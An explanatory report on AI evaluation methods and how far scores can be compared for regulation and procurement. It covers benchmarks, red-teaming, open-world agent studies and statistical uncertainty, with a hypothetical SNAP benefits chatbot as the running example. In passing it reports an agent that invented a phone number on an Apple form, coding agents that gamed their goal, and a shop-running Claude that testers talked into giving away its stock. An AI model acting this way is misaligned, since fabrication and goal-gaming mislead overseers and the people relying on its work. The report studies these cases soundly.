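# Types of AI evaluation and how far their results can be compared for policy and procurement

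## What an AI evaluation is and who uses the results

An AI evaluation measures or anticipates how an artificial intelligence system behaves, or what effects it has, to inform a decision. The decision might be a developer's (whether to release a new chatbot), a regulator's (whether stricter rules apply to it) or a buyer's (whether to pay for it). Evaluators use very different methods. Some put the same questions to dozens of systems and count the correct answers. Some try to provoke a system into misbehaving. Others give it a long piece of real work and closely review what it did, or run an experiment in which some people have its help and others do not. Most of these methods produce a number, usually a percentage, and officials who write rules or sign contracts then have to work out whether they can compare one percentage with another.

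This definition is close to the one in *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025), a survey of the field by Burden, Tešić and colleagues. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science uses the word more narrowly. Its members are nine countries and the European Union. In its guidance document *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), an evaluation is a single set of tasks. A footnote adds that others often call such a set a benchmark and use "evaluation" only for the testing activity as a whole.

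### The basic terms

A hypothetical example helps explain the remaining terms. A county benefits office is considering buying a chatbot to answer residents' questions about the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the US program formerly known as food stamps. The *model* is the trained network that produces the text, which the vendor probably licenses from a large AI company. The *system*, which is what residents use, is that model plus everything the vendor has added to it, including written instructions, a tool for looking up current rules, and filters that block certain topics.

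The *construct* is the ability, tendency or risk that the evaluators want to measure. Here it might be the ability to give residents correct and complete guidance on SNAP. Evaluators can't observe an ability directly, so they choose tasks to represent it. Construct validity is how well those tasks represent it. The *protocol* is the full set of procedures the evaluators follow, including how they word the questions, which tools they provide, how many attempts they allow and how they mark the answers. The *score* is the resulting figure.

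The same model can score very differently depending on how it is tested. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* tested 12 models under four conditions, using SNAP questions that the company prepared with policy experts. With a single reply and no tools, the models met an average of 28.2% of the marking criteria. Web search raised the average to 32.7%. When the models could ask follow-up questions of another AI playing the benefits client, they averaged 52.7% without search and 58.4% with it. Search is part of the system being tested, while the simulated client who supplies missing details is part of the test protocol, and the client raised scores far more than search did. An office that sees 28% in one vendor's brochure and 58% in another's might therefore be comparing two results for the same model.

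Each question has about seven criteria, and another AI model judges whether the reply meets each one. On a sample of 124 criteria, that judge agreed with human experts 80.6% of the time. By October 2026 the leading model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, had scored 76.93%, meaning that its replies met roughly three-quarters of the criteria. This does not mean that three in four residents would get a right answer, because a reply can meet six of seven criteria and still omit a crucial deadline.

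### Six approaches

Tests like this one are the most familiar kind of evaluation. To see what other kinds exist, Burden and colleagues collected just over 125 papers on evaluating AI of all kinds, including image classifiers and self-driving cars. They annotated each paper for its goals, methods and research culture, and sorted the papers into six approaches, or "paradigms".

Benchmarking accounts for 72 of the papers, or 57%. Evaluators give many systems the same standardised tasks under constant conditions and compare summary scores. They reason that any difference must then come from the systems themselves. Safety evaluations (10%) focus more on the worst case than the average. Evaluators look for dangerous abilities or harmful replies, often through red-teaming, a deliberate attempt to make a system behave in ways it should not. At the benefits office, a red-teamer might try to talk the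 chatbot into disclosing another resident's case file. Failed attempts are only weak evidence that the chatbot is safe, because a different attempt might have worked.

Two approaches draw heavily on psychology. In construct-oriented work (12%), researchers use the pattern of a system's answers to estimate an underlying ability, much as school tests estimate a pupil's grasp of mathematics. They might separate the chatbot's reading of the rules from its arithmetic, since a wrong answer about income limits could come from either. In exploratory work (14%), researchers start from a hunch about how a system behaves and design tasks to support it or rule it out. One well-known result is the "reversal curse", in which language models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A".

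Another approach (7.9%) comes from engineering and is called TEVV, for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Its practitioners borrow from formal software checking and aim for guarantees, such as a limit on how badly a self-driving system can perform. Such guarantees require a deep understanding of the system, which is often lacking for large language models. The smallest group, with four papers (3.2%), studies real-world impact. Its researchers test AI assistance roughly as a medical trial tests a new drug, by measuring what it changes for the people who get it.

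Burden and colleagues chose papers for variety, concentrated on the last five years and did not try to be exhaustive, so these shares are not a census. They also counted a few papers twice, so the shares add up to slightly more than 100%. Choosing varied papers probably understates how dominant benchmarking is, while the recent wave of work on language models, as they concede, may overstate it. They left out studies of how people react to AI, which may have made the real-world group smaller. Still, the gap between 57% and 3% is wide, because benchmarks are easier to run. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes them as particularly useful for organisations short of time, expertise or resources. Trials with people raise ethical and logistical problems and are too slow to keep up with the technology.

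The terminology is unsettled. NIST uses "testing, evaluation, verification and validation" (TEVV) for the assessment of AI in general, including interviews with users. The outline of its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) makes "evaluation" the umbrella term and treats testing as one method among many, with a strictly specified and repeatable procedure. Verification checks that a product meets its specification, and validation checks that it meets the needs of its intended use. A chatbot could pass verification by doing everything the contract lists but fail validation because the contract left out something residents ask about every day. NIST was still asking the public to comment on all four definitions in August 2026, in the notice for NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026).

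### Two simpler divisions

Other organisations draw fewer distinctions. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University sorts safety evaluations by what the evaluators examine. Model safety evaluations examine only a model's outputs, to find out whether the model is capable of something. Contextual safety evaluations examine what people do with the model, to find out whether it is useful to them. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, uses two scales. One is the breadth of the question, from an open search for unforeseen harms to the measurement of a single metric. The other is independence, meaning how much control the organisation under scrutiny has over the inquiry and what happens to the findings.

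The two classifications treat red-teaming differently. CSET counts it as contextual because the testers play people trying to get round the safeguards. On Bogen's scale, it is at the broad end when testers search freely for unknown harms, and much further towards the narrow end when specialists test one named safeguard.

For the benefits office, CSET's distinction is probably the one to apply first, since results can differ considerably once ordinary people are using a system. In a pilot that NIST (2025) reported, expert annotators rated the risk of a meal-planning application at 6.30 out of 10 when it answered a short fixed list of prompts, and at 3.56 when ordinary testers talked to it. That is only one application, but the gap is large, and fewer people would expect the lower rating to come from ordinary use. Bogen's scale covers the evaluator's independence, which CSET's distinction leaves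 out. Results from a vendor and an outsider can deserve different amounts of trust even if both ran identical questions.

### Four questions to ask of any evaluation

A newcomer can draw most of these distinctions by asking what the evaluators tested, which tasks they used, who or what judged the output, and what claim the result is meant to support. Burden and colleagues annotated their papers using versions of all four questions. For example, tasks can come from real operation, a sample of realistic cases or an evaluator's own design, and a judge may use an answer key, a marking rubric or personal opinion.

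The same questions can be applied to two further pieces of research on government chatbots. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) built a set of 770 difficult multiple-choice questions on SNAP rules in California. They tested a working chatbot from the company Nava on the study's questions and ran an experiment with 125 caseworkers from non-profits in Los Angeles, most of whom saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers scripted these suggestions to control how many were correct. In Britain, the Government Digital Service ran two public pilots of GOV.UK Chat, an assistant that answers from published government guidance, and summarised them in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

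| Source | What did they test? | On which tasks? | Who or what judged? | For what claim? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vals AI | Claude Opus 5 with web search and follow-up questions | Open SNAP questions from across the US | An AI judge with an expert rubric | How models compare as a source of SNAP guidance | 76.9% of criteria met |
| Gosciak and colleagues | Nava's chatbot alone | Multiple-choice SNAP questions for California | An answer key from experts | How accurate a real chatbot is | 85% correct |
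| Gosciak and colleagues | Caseworkers who saw suggestions that were 96–100% correct | 45 questions of the same kind | The same answer key | Whether a chatbot makes caseworkers more accurate | 76.3% correct, against 49% without help |
| Government Digital Service | GOV.UK Chat as a complete system | Questions on UK government services | Subject experts and automated tools | Whether the service is ready for wider release | 90% accurate |

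Ranking these rows by the last column would be meaningless, even though GOV.UK Chat has the highest score. Guessing alone earns 20 to 25% on the multiple-choice questions, but gives no such advantage on open questions. Scores also depend on which questions are asked. Nava's chatbot scored 85% on all the questions in the study, but would have scored 76 to 82% on the sets of 45 that the caseworkers saw.

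The table does support one direct comparison, between caseworkers with and without suggestions, because both groups took the same kind of assessment and were assigned at random. Those with suggestions reached only 76% accuracy, although nearly every suggestion they saw was correct, because they did not always follow good advice. An office that buys a 98% accurate chatbot therefore cannot assume that its caseworkers will be 98% accurate.

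The four questions can be hard to answer. Manheim complains in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that evaluators sometimes fail to report the model version or the tools, and often leave the purpose of the evaluation unclear.

Knowing an evaluation's purpose matters a great deal when two groups use the same term differently. Burden and colleagues give the example of "capability evaluation", which developers use to find out whether a system is safe to release and adopters use to find out whether it can do a job. In the invented benefits office example, the AI company might run a capability evaluation before release to see whether its model can supply protocols for experiments on dangerous viruses, and its safety staff would hope for a low score. The office might then commission its own capability evaluation to see whether the chatbot can work out a household's countable income,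 and would hope for a high score. If the vendor's salesperson says that the model "did well on its capability evaluations", the office may have learnt something about biosecurity but not whether the chatbot can handle food stamp cases. The EU's AI Act also uses "evaluation" both for measuring capabilities and for identifying risks.

### What public bodies do with the results

Public bodies use evaluation results mainly to classify AI systems, decide whether to allow or restrict them, choose which to buy, and monitor them after deployment. Each use requires a different comparison.

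Classifying a system means deciding which rules apply to it, as the EU does when it places extra duties on the most capable general-purpose models. This requires comparing each model with a fixed threshold rather than ranking the models. A given score therefore has to mean the same thing for every developer, which is hard to ensure. Suppose a regulator set the threshold at 50% on the Vals AI questions. The average model would score well below it when allowed a single reply, but above it when allowed a conversation. Unless the regulator also fixed the protocol, developers could choose their category by choosing how to run the test.

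A decision to allow or restrict a system depends on the harm it could cause, so the natural comparison is with a world in which people do not have the system. CSET points out that a model's ability to supply information does not show how easily a person could have found it elsewhere. The authority also needs a limit on acceptable harm, and Bogen recommends that evaluators define it before testing, presumably because a limit chosen afterwards is easy to adjust to fit the result. An average score is of little use here, because one serious failure in a thousand conversations may be enough to keep a product off the market but would barely change the average.

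Buyers need to rank rival systems by comparing them on the same tasks at about the same time. The tasks should resemble the buyer's own, and the comparison should include the existing service, since even the best chatbot on offer may be worse than the current telephone line. This is validation in NIST's sense, and it requires knowledge of the office that vendors lack and public leaderboards don't reflect. Rankings also go out of date. The UK's Open Data Institute (ODI), which built a benchmark of questions that citizens put to government, warns against long contracts based on a temporary lead in price or benchmark scores.

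Once a system is running, the people responsible for it mainly need to compare its current performance with its past performance. The Government Digital Service reports that the accuracy of GOV.UK Chat rose from 76% at its earliest measurement to 90%, and credits its data scientists' work and better underlying models. Such a claim holds only if the questions and the marking stay reasonably constant while the system changes. A system that stays the same can also become less accurate when the rules it describes change. SNAP is going through its largest policy changes since the 1990s, according to Vals AI, so a chatbot that gave correct answers last year may now be wrong. The way people use a system can change too. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a benefits chatbot that made caseworkers markedly more accurate. The evaluation, which included a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles,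 found that caseworkers tended to use the chatbot less over time.

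## Exploratory and open-world testing

Most people first evaluate an AI system informally, by typing in a few questions and reading the answers. In the hypothetical benefits office, a caseworker might try last week's strangest SNAP case on the chatbot and notice that it never asks whether anyone in the household is a student. The caseworker has no fixed list of tasks or scoring rule, and chooses each question after reading the last answer. This kind of testing is cheap, and someone who knows the job can find a serious fault within minutes. But nobody else can repeat it exactly, and testers may stop once they have seen what they expected.

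Specialists also compare models by using them. Two leading models, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, came out in the same week of February 2026 with almost equal headline benchmark scores. Lambert's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* reports that people told them apart by using them, especially on long tasks. Other testers give each new model the same favourite puzzle. *My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5* describes a text adventure built around a rotating room whose openings have to line up with gaps in the neighbouring rooms. Earlier models often placed the rooms correctly but got the alignment wrong. The blogger calls this a benchmark, and the task is fixed, but it is only one task.

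Expert probing is more structured. A specialist decides beforehand which tasks matter and what good work looks like, then examines the output in detail. In February 2026 Anson Ho, of the research group Epoch AI, gave two AI tools three tasks from Ho's job: rebuilding an interactive web page for an economic model, writing an article in Epoch's style, and moving another article from Google Docs to two websites. Formatting problems and invented facts repeatedly hampered the work. Epoch can learn a good deal from this about how well the tools do Ho's job, but the standard is one expert's judgment. A benchmark has fixed tasks and a scoring rule, so it can rank models, but it covers only what its designers thought to include.

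An open-world evaluation takes expert probing further. Evaluators give an AI agent (a system that acts by itself, for example by running programs or filling in web forms) a long, loosely constrained real-world task, let it try once or a few times, and closely read the record of what it did. The term comes from Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. They separate these evaluations from benchmarks on five dimensions:

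- whether the agent works with live services and real people or in a sealed test environment
- whether the task would take a person days or weeks rather than minutes or hours
- whether there are few enough tasks to inspect each one closely
- whether people may step in when something irrelevant blocks the agent
- whether the assessment rests mainly on reading the logs or on an average score

No single dimension is decisive. Ho's three tasks took hours, and Kapoor and colleagues still count them.

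### The first CRUX experiment

The same researchers run a project called CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) to carry out such evaluations regularly. In the first, they told an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it on Apple's App Store. They were less interested in the programming than in the administrative steps, which required the agent to obtain signing certificates, put a privacy policy online, complete Apple's questionnaires and get the app through Apple's review.

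The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, a *scaffold* (software that lets a model operate a computer over long periods). The team gave it a virtual Mac with almost unrestricted permissions, plus email, GitHub and Apple developer accounts. The agent succeeded if the app was published, and the team also counted how often it needed help that it should not have needed. They told the agent that it was being evaluated and could freely hand over obstacles such as CAPTCHAs. Two dry runs, which stopped before contacting Apple's reviewers, exposed faults in the set-up.

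In the real run, the agent took about 45 minutes to build a breathing-exercise app, complete the paperwork and submit it. Apple approved the app ten days later. The run cost about $991, of which only $25 went on building and submitting. Nearly all the rest paid for the agent to check every five minutes whether Apple had replied. Partway through, the agent, unprompted, passed these checks to subagents (helper copies with less to read) and shortened its memory files, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. A study could correctly report the cost of this run as either $25 or $991, so cost figures from two such studies mean little without a breakdown.

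People stepped in five times, four of them because of Apple's rules, such as a security dialog that blocks clicks made by software, or because of a crash in OpenClaw. The fifth was avoidable, since the team had already given the agent the login details it could not find. After a hint, the agent found another stored key and carried on.

The agent also made a mistake that had not required intervention. When Apple's form asked for a phone number, the agent made one up instead of asking for one. Kapoor and colleagues suspect that their instructions contributed, because they had told the agent that unnecessary requests for help would count against it. They had recorded every action, screenshot and step of written reasoning, and checked on progress daily, but they discovered the false number only in a later review of the logs. They have published those logs and concede that they may have missed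 other things, because the record of a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens (word fragments). The app has a sound switch that does nothing, and its store listing shows a badly formatted screenshot. Apple approved the app despite both faults, so publication in its store is a fairly low standard of quality.

### Three contrasting cases

Most of the other projects that Kapoor and colleagues survey are harder to interpret. For example, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that turns source code into a form a computer can run. The work took two weeks and cost about $20,000. The compiler could compile the Linux kernel and passed 99% of a demanding test suite, but the programs it produced ran less efficiently than those from GCC, the standard free compiler, even with GCC's optimisations switched off. Enthusiasts thought the agents had done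 months of expert work in days, while critics objected that no professional would ship such a compiler. Both views were reasonable because Carlini had not made clear whether the project was meant to measure sustained work on a well-specified task or the production of usable software.

Human help can also determine whether an agent succeeds. Dimitris Papailiopoulos and collaborators asked two coding agents to train a small neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Both agents gamed the goal when left alone. With a person guiding it, one agent, Claude Code, succeeded, and the network could do multi-step computations that were not in its training data. A headline that an AI had "trained a computer" would be true only of the guided condition.

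The later CRUX experiment, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, with one agent working on each. The agents could not look up the answers because they were not yet public. They used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw and had six days, $3,000 for model use and separate funds for computing. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results, an arrangement the team calls a *shadow evaluation*.

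The graders gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashed machines, but they struggled to choose what to pursue. One planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five hours. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, even though their own automated reviewers had never recommended acceptance. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers, which may have made them harsher. But when the team reran one question with a different model and scaffold (GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex), most of the same weaknesses reappeared. The experiment dates from July 2026 and did not include Anthropic's strongest model at the time, whose abilities in AI research the company had deliberately limited.

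### One success and many

The app experiment showed that an agent can get an app into the App Store with very little help, but one run is much weaker evidence of how often an agent would succeed. An agent that works only 5% of the time would still produce this result one time in twenty. By convention, 5% is therefore the lower limit of the success rates compatible with the result (a one-sided 95% bound). The run can't rule out a success rate as low as 5% or as high as 99%, though it doesn't make 5% likely.

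The same reasoning applies to a run of successes. If the failure rate is *f*, the chance of getting through *n* independent attempts without a failure is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving gives the highest failure rate still compatible with a perfect record:

| Attempts, all successful | The true failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
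| 59 | 5% |

Ten flawless cases shown to the benefits office therefore do not rule out that a vendor's system fails on one case in four. Lowering the upper bound on the failure rate to 5% takes 59 successes in a row, which would cost more than $58,000 at the price of the first CRUX run. How often an agent fails is easier to study with short tasks in a sealed environment. *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed* (Kundu, 2026) describes Microsoft's ThinkingBox, which checks the records an agent leaves behind and tests whether it can succeed twenty times in a row. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has only a 12% chance of doing so.

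These bounds assume that the attempts are independent, that conditions stay the same, and that the evaluators report every attempt. The last assumption often matters most. An agent with a 5% success rate has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty tries, and a developer could publish that one success without reporting the rest. Kirgis and colleagues make this complaint about AI-written papers that pass peer review, because outsiders don't know how many others the developer submitted. The bounds also cover only repeats of the same task, so even 59 breathing apps would be little evidence of how an agent would do on a banking app.

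Small samples also limit what evaluators can conclude from failures. Two rejections in two attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to 78%. The evidence that current agents struggle with open-ended research therefore comes more from the logs, where the same weaknesses recur from run to run, than from the number of rejections.

Whether it matters how often a system succeeds depends on who is using the result. A system that handles one case in twenty correctly is useless to a benefits office, but Apple has reason to worry about the same 5% success rate, because a spammer can keep trying. At $25 an attempt, ignoring set-up and monitoring, each published app would cost about $500. The researchers told Apple about their findings four weeks before publishing.

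### Are the results just anecdotes?

Kapoor and colleagues admit that such work is easy to dismiss as unscientific, since each study typically has a sample of one and no one can cleanly reproduce it. This is a valid objection to claims about frequency, but a much weaker objection to doing the studies at all. A benchmark that recorded only whether the app was published would have marked the run as a success and missed the invented phone number and the agent's unprompted cost-cutting. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop, and *Wall Street Journal* staff talked it into giving away the stock. A test designer could now write a benchmark question about that failure, but before the experiment would have had to anticipate it.

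There is also some evidence that these studies do more than confirm what the researchers already believed. Before sharing any results, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve of their coauthors for predictions. Ten expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would not, and they were right. But nine of the eleven who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors, which did not happen. Seven of eleven expected cherry-picked results, but the team read the logs and found that agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

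*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) calls log analysis the only way to verify that evaluations measure what they are supposed to. That seems too strong. The caseworker experiment in Los Angeles answered its question by comparing groups of people, without using any agent's logs. Logs also need interpreting. One of the graders thought the agent's results reflected choices made after the fact, which is hard to reconcile with the team's more favourable reading. The coauthors also disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or had locked themselves into an early idea. Some of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed. It is safest to rely on the logs for what happened (five of the 42 planned hours were used) and to treat explanations of why it happened with more caution.

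### What it would take to compare two studies

Before comparing two open-world evaluations, a reader needs to know what each was meant to measure, exactly what the agent was told, and which model and scaffold it used. A commenter on *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a summary of the second CRUX experiment, asked for all the scaffold's operating prompts, because keeping to a budget or deciding when work is finished may depend on the scaffold as much as on the model. Evaluators should also record every human intervention and the reason for it, break down the costs, state who judged the result and by what standard, and release the logs. Kapoor and colleagues recommend most of this, and found that almost every published study lacked at least one important element. Evaluators should also report the number of attempts, including abandoned ones.

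Openness can conflict with other aims. Ghosh (2026) points out in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* that private methods and data are harder for others to scrutinise. But the second CRUX experiment depended on unpublished questions, and the team held back the detailed logs for one of its two papers because the original was still private.

The two CRUX experiments are unusually well documented, but their results can't be compared directly. Both used OpenClaw with a Claude model, and one succeeded while the other failed. Kirgis and colleagues take this as a sign that agents cope better with engineering than with open-ended research. They may well be right, but the model version and the judges also changed between the experiments. Apple's reviewers passed an app whose sound switch didn't work, while specialists who had spent months on the same questions judged the research papers.

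Documentation cannot make up for too few runs either. If the same agent might succeed on one run and fail on the next, running two agents once each cannot show which is better, and Kapoor and colleagues accept that their method does not produce clean rankings. The test also changes over time, because Apple can revise its review process and more worked solutions appear online, now including the published logs of the first experiment. An agent that repeats the task next year will therefore face a different test. If two vendors each show the benefits office one complicated case handled from start to finish, the office learns that both systems can do it, but not which one to buy.

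## Standardised benchmarks

To choose between two vendors, the benefits office would have to give both systems the same cases, and enough of them that one lucky answer would hardly affect the result. A benchmark does this for many models, using a fixed rule to mark the answers.

### Building and running a benchmark

Designing a benchmark starts with the construct, the ability it is meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and used GSM8K, a popular mathematics test, as a worked example. GSM8K's creators wanted to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. They chose grade-school word problems with short answers as the task, and the share of answers that exactly match the key as the metric.

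The benefits office could build its own benchmark in the same way. In this invented example, staff first write down what they mean by good SNAP guidance and what they are leaving out, such as appeals. They draw 200 cases at random from last year's files and remove the names. Two senior caseworkers answer every case separately, then settle their disagreements to produce an answer key. Staff then set the protocol, run each vendor's system on all 200 cases and compare its answers with the key.

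A standardised benchmark gives every system the same cases, marking and number of attempts. If one system scores 82% and another 74%, the gap is therefore due to either chance or a real difference between the systems. This reasoning fails if prompts or tools differ between runs, as they often do in published results.

The protocol also needs a rule for refusals. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 declined some test questions because of its safeguards. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, it ranked highest on the questions it answered itself, but fell significantly where testers counted refusals as failures. Scoring only the answered questions and counting refusals as failures are both defensible, but a buyer whose staff would meet those refusals every day should probably count them as failures.

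### Marking the answers

Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to mark, because a program can compare each answer with the key. Bean and colleagues found that 40% of the benchmarks they reviewed include them, and that 81.3% use exact matching for at least some of their scoring. But models can exploit the format, and few real jobs consist of choosing from a list of answers.

Open answers usually need a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should contain. Rubrics allow partial credit, but an answer can satisfy every point and still be poor. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tried detailed rubrics for freelance projects but dropped them because some work, especially design, met the listed requirements but fell short of professional standards.

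In an agent benchmark, the model has to act as well as answer. For example, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* include tasks in investment banking, corporate law and consulting that would take a professional several hours, which agents attempt with Google's office software. Evaluators can check the files or records an agent leaves behind, but they still need a correct answer key. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes grading errors in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. An agent that confidently and correctly solved a task with a faulty key was marked wrong and so looked overconfident. When only verified tasks were counted, almost every agent scored better at predicting its own failures.

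Benchmark developers increasingly use another AI model to mark answers. Bean and colleagues found such judges in 17.1% of benchmarks, and the share has probably grown since their review, which stops at 2024. An AI judge can mark thousands of open answers overnight. Developers usually check it against human experts and publish an agreement rate, such as the 80.6% for Vals AI's judge, but this rate does not show whether the judge's marks tend to be too high or too low. A judge that is equally generous to every model may still rank them correctly but score them all too high. This matters little to a buyer choosing between vendors, but it can put a model on the wrong side of a regulator's fixed threshold.

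### What the percentage estimates

Suppose a model scores 80% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions. This score can stand for two different quantities, according to *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3). *Benchmark accuracy* is how well the model does on these 198 questions. *Generalised accuracy* is how well it would do on the whole class of similar questions from which these ones come. Statisticians call the quantity that a score is supposed to estimate its *estimand*, and evaluators often don't state it.

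The benefits office cares about generalised accuracy because next year's residents will bring different cases. The usual measure of uncertainty is the standard error, which is roughly how much a score would typically vary from one sample of questions to another. For a proportion *p* on *n* questions it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here gives √(0.8 × 0.2/198) = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, from roughly 74% to 86%.

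The calculation treats the questions as a random sample, which they rarely are. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used any random sampling, and 12.3% relied entirely on whatever data was easily available. The uncertainty about performance on a wider class of questions is therefore often larger than calculated.

The same 2.8 points would overstate the uncertainty in benchmark accuracy. The questions are fixed, so the only uncertainty comes from the model's own inconsistency, and a model that always gave the same answers would have none. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, notes that two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A vendor could truthfully advertise a difference in benchmark accuracy to a buyer who needs to know whether the models differ in generalised accuracy.

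Running each question several times reduces only part of the uncertainty. The standard error of generalised accuracy is √((*B* + *W*/*k*)/*n*), where *B* is the variance between questions, *W* is the variance from the model's inconsistency on a single question, *k* is the number of runs per question and *n* is the number of questions. If *B* and *W* each made up half of the total in the example above, five runs would cut the error from 2.8 to 2.2 points, but even unlimited runs would leave it at 2.0 unless more questions were added.

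Keller and colleagues recommend that evaluators consider a *generalised linear mixed model*, a statistical method that other fields have used for years. In its simplest form it has one equation:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = ability − difficulty

Here *p* is the chance that a particular AI model answers a particular question correctly. An AI model with an ability of 1.4 has an 80% chance on a question of average difficulty (zero), but only a 35% chance on one with a difficulty of 2. The method is "mixed" because it estimates each AI model's ability as a fixed quantity but treats the difficulties as random draws from a wider population of questions. It can therefore estimate accuracy on questions from that population that are not in the benchmark.

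The researchers tested the method on 22 leading models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (mostly reasoning puzzles) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages). It produced much the same accuracy estimates as simple averages, with narrower confidence intervals. However, it requires more assumptions, though evaluators can check some of them against the data.

GPQA's chemistry questions were especially hard for the models, but the difficulty labels assigned by the question writers were only weakly related to which questions the models got wrong. If that holds elsewhere, a benefits office can't assume that a chatbot that handles the cases staff find hard will also handle the ones they find easy.

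An average benchmark score doesn't show whether models make the same mistakes each time. In BIG-Bench Hard, a set of models averaged about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about simple tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are logically valid. Performance varied more from question to question on the penguin task, but the models were more consistent when they answered the same question repeatedly. An office could learn to recognise a chatbot's regular mistakes and send those cases to a person, but not if the mistakes change each time.

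The Princeton University researchers make the same argument about agents and recommend running every task several times. In a study of 14 models, they ran each task five times and found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while overall reliability improved only slightly. They call these findings preliminary because they used a limited set of benchmarks.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

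Suppose a second model scores 75% on the same 198 questions, five points below the first. Treating the two scores as independent gives this difference a standard error of 4.2 points. On that assumption, the first model could be anywhere from 3 points worse to 13 points better, so the comparison doesn't establish which model is better.

But both models faced the same questions, so a hard set would have lowered both scores. A paired comparison uses this fact by looking at each question in turn. In this invented set of results, Model A answers 158 questions correctly and Model B 148:

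| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 144 | 14 |
| **A wrong** | 4 | 36 |

The models have the same result on 180 questions, so those questions don't help to show which is better. Of the other 18, A answers 14 correctly and B answers 4. The standard error of the difference is now √(14 + 4 − (14 − 4)²/198)/198, or 2.1 points, and the interval runs from about 1 to 9 points in A's favour. Because this interval excludes zero, the same answers now support the conclusion that A is better on this benchmark.

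On Mercor's agent benchmark, Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 scores 75.5% and Opus 5.5 scores 73.5%, each with a margin of error of nearly five points. The overlap between these margins doesn't prove that the models are tied, because a paired comparison might still separate them. Readers can make that comparison only if evaluators publish results question by question. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

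### Leaked questions

Developers train language models on text from the internet, which may include a benchmark's questions and answers. A model trained on them can recall an answer instead of working it out. This is called *contamination*, and Bean and colleagues think it likely to occur even when developers act in good faith. When researchers wrote new questions similar to those in GSM8K, models scored significantly lower on them than on the originals, probably because of contamination.

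Even without exact copies, developers who keep adjusting their methods to improve on one popular test will end up with methods that suit that test. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compare this to teaching a high-school student to the SAT.

Contamination undermines the argument for constant conditions, because the same question can test reasoning in one model and memory in another. Pairing doesn't correct this, and may even make a false difference look reliable by giving it a small margin of error. Bean and colleagues advise benchmark designers to keep some questions secret and to include a "canary string", a distinctive piece of text that developers can search for to find the benchmark and remove it from training data. Designers can also use a program to generate new questions for each test.

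NIST launched its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) in July 2026 partly to solve this problem. Under the programme's road map (NIST, 2026), organisations can submit an unpublished dataset and a task, and developers can submit models. NIST then runs the models on the hidden data and publishes their scores with margins of uncertainty. *AITE Overview* describes three initial tasks, all of which involve interpreting images. The first published scores, in *AITE Test Results*, are for one unnamed example model released in autumn 2025.

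| Task | Trials | Metric (lower is better) | Score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell whether a measurement of a quantum device shows one electron trap, two or none | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 (0.24–0.30) |
| Decide whether a set of human genetic variants is correct | 10,000 | Average error rate | 0.561 (0.549–0.572) |
| Decide whether three video frames show a public safety event | 3,000 | Detection cost, a weighted mix of misses and false alarms | 0.069 (0.031–0.104) |

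The three scores use different metrics, so the lowest number does not indicate the model's best subject. The genetics score is the easiest to interpret because tossing a coin would produce an average error rate of 0.5. The model did slightly worse than that, which is unlikely to be bad luck over 10,000 trials.

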